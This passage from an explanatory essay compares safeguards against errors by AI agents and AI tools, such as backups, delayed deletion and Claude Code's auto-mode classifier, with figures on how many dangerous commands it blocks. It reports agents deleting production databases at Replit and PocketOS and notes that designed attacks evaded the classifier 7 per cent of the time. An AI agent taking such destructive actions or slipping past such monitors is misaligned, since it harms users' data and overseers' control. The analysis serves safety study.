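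Unlike many reviewers, the pathologists could examine the tissue images themselves, were trained to interpret them, and were responsible for making a diagnosis rather than approving one. The American rule on medical translation provides some of these advantages by requiring a qualified translator. Still, the low rate of harm may be due as much to the AI system's accuracy as to the pathologists' care. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how often the system was wrong and how often the pathologists overruled it.

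### Checks that do not depend on attention

Some safeguards work even if nobody notices the error at the moment it happens.

| Check | What people still have to do | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Backup stored elsewhere | Set it up, and notice the loss later | Work done since the last copy, or harm outside the data |
| Delayed deletion | Notice the loss before the delay ends | An interruption to the service in the meantime |
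| Link from each sentence to the audio | Follow the link and listen | A symptom that the note leaves out |
| Second system that compares output with its source | Deal with what it blocks or flags | An error that both systems share |

Backups have the clearest record of working, since they restored the deleted databases at both Replit and PocketOS. A delay would have let PocketOS itself undo the deletion. Neither safeguard requires anyone to understand the agent's command. But they can't help a patient who has already taken the wrong medicine or an asylum seeker whose claim a judge has refused.

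Links to the audio would let a reviewer check the source faster, if the recording still exists. With a link, a social worker could have gone straight to the remark behind a false warning of suicidal thoughts. But the experiment with 46 physicians is a reason for caution, because a source that seems to support an error can make people more likely to accept it. A link also has to start from a written sentence, so it can't lead a reviewer to something that was left out.

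Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate AI classifier to check each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent), and its performance did not decline in long sessions. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked to 943 (89.6 per cent), an increase of little more than half a percentage point.

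Results from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because an AI model graded the harm.

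The classifier can be wrong too. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7 per cent of deliberately designed attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. A checker that reads the same faulty information as the agent may repeat the agent's mistake, as could have happened with the wrong database address in Bruno Lemos's project settings. A checker can also block the right action. At the Mythic Society, a safety filter reportedly stopped the agent from halting its own deletion.

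Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This is more realistic for someone who sees one such change a week than for someone who has already approved 50 commands that day.
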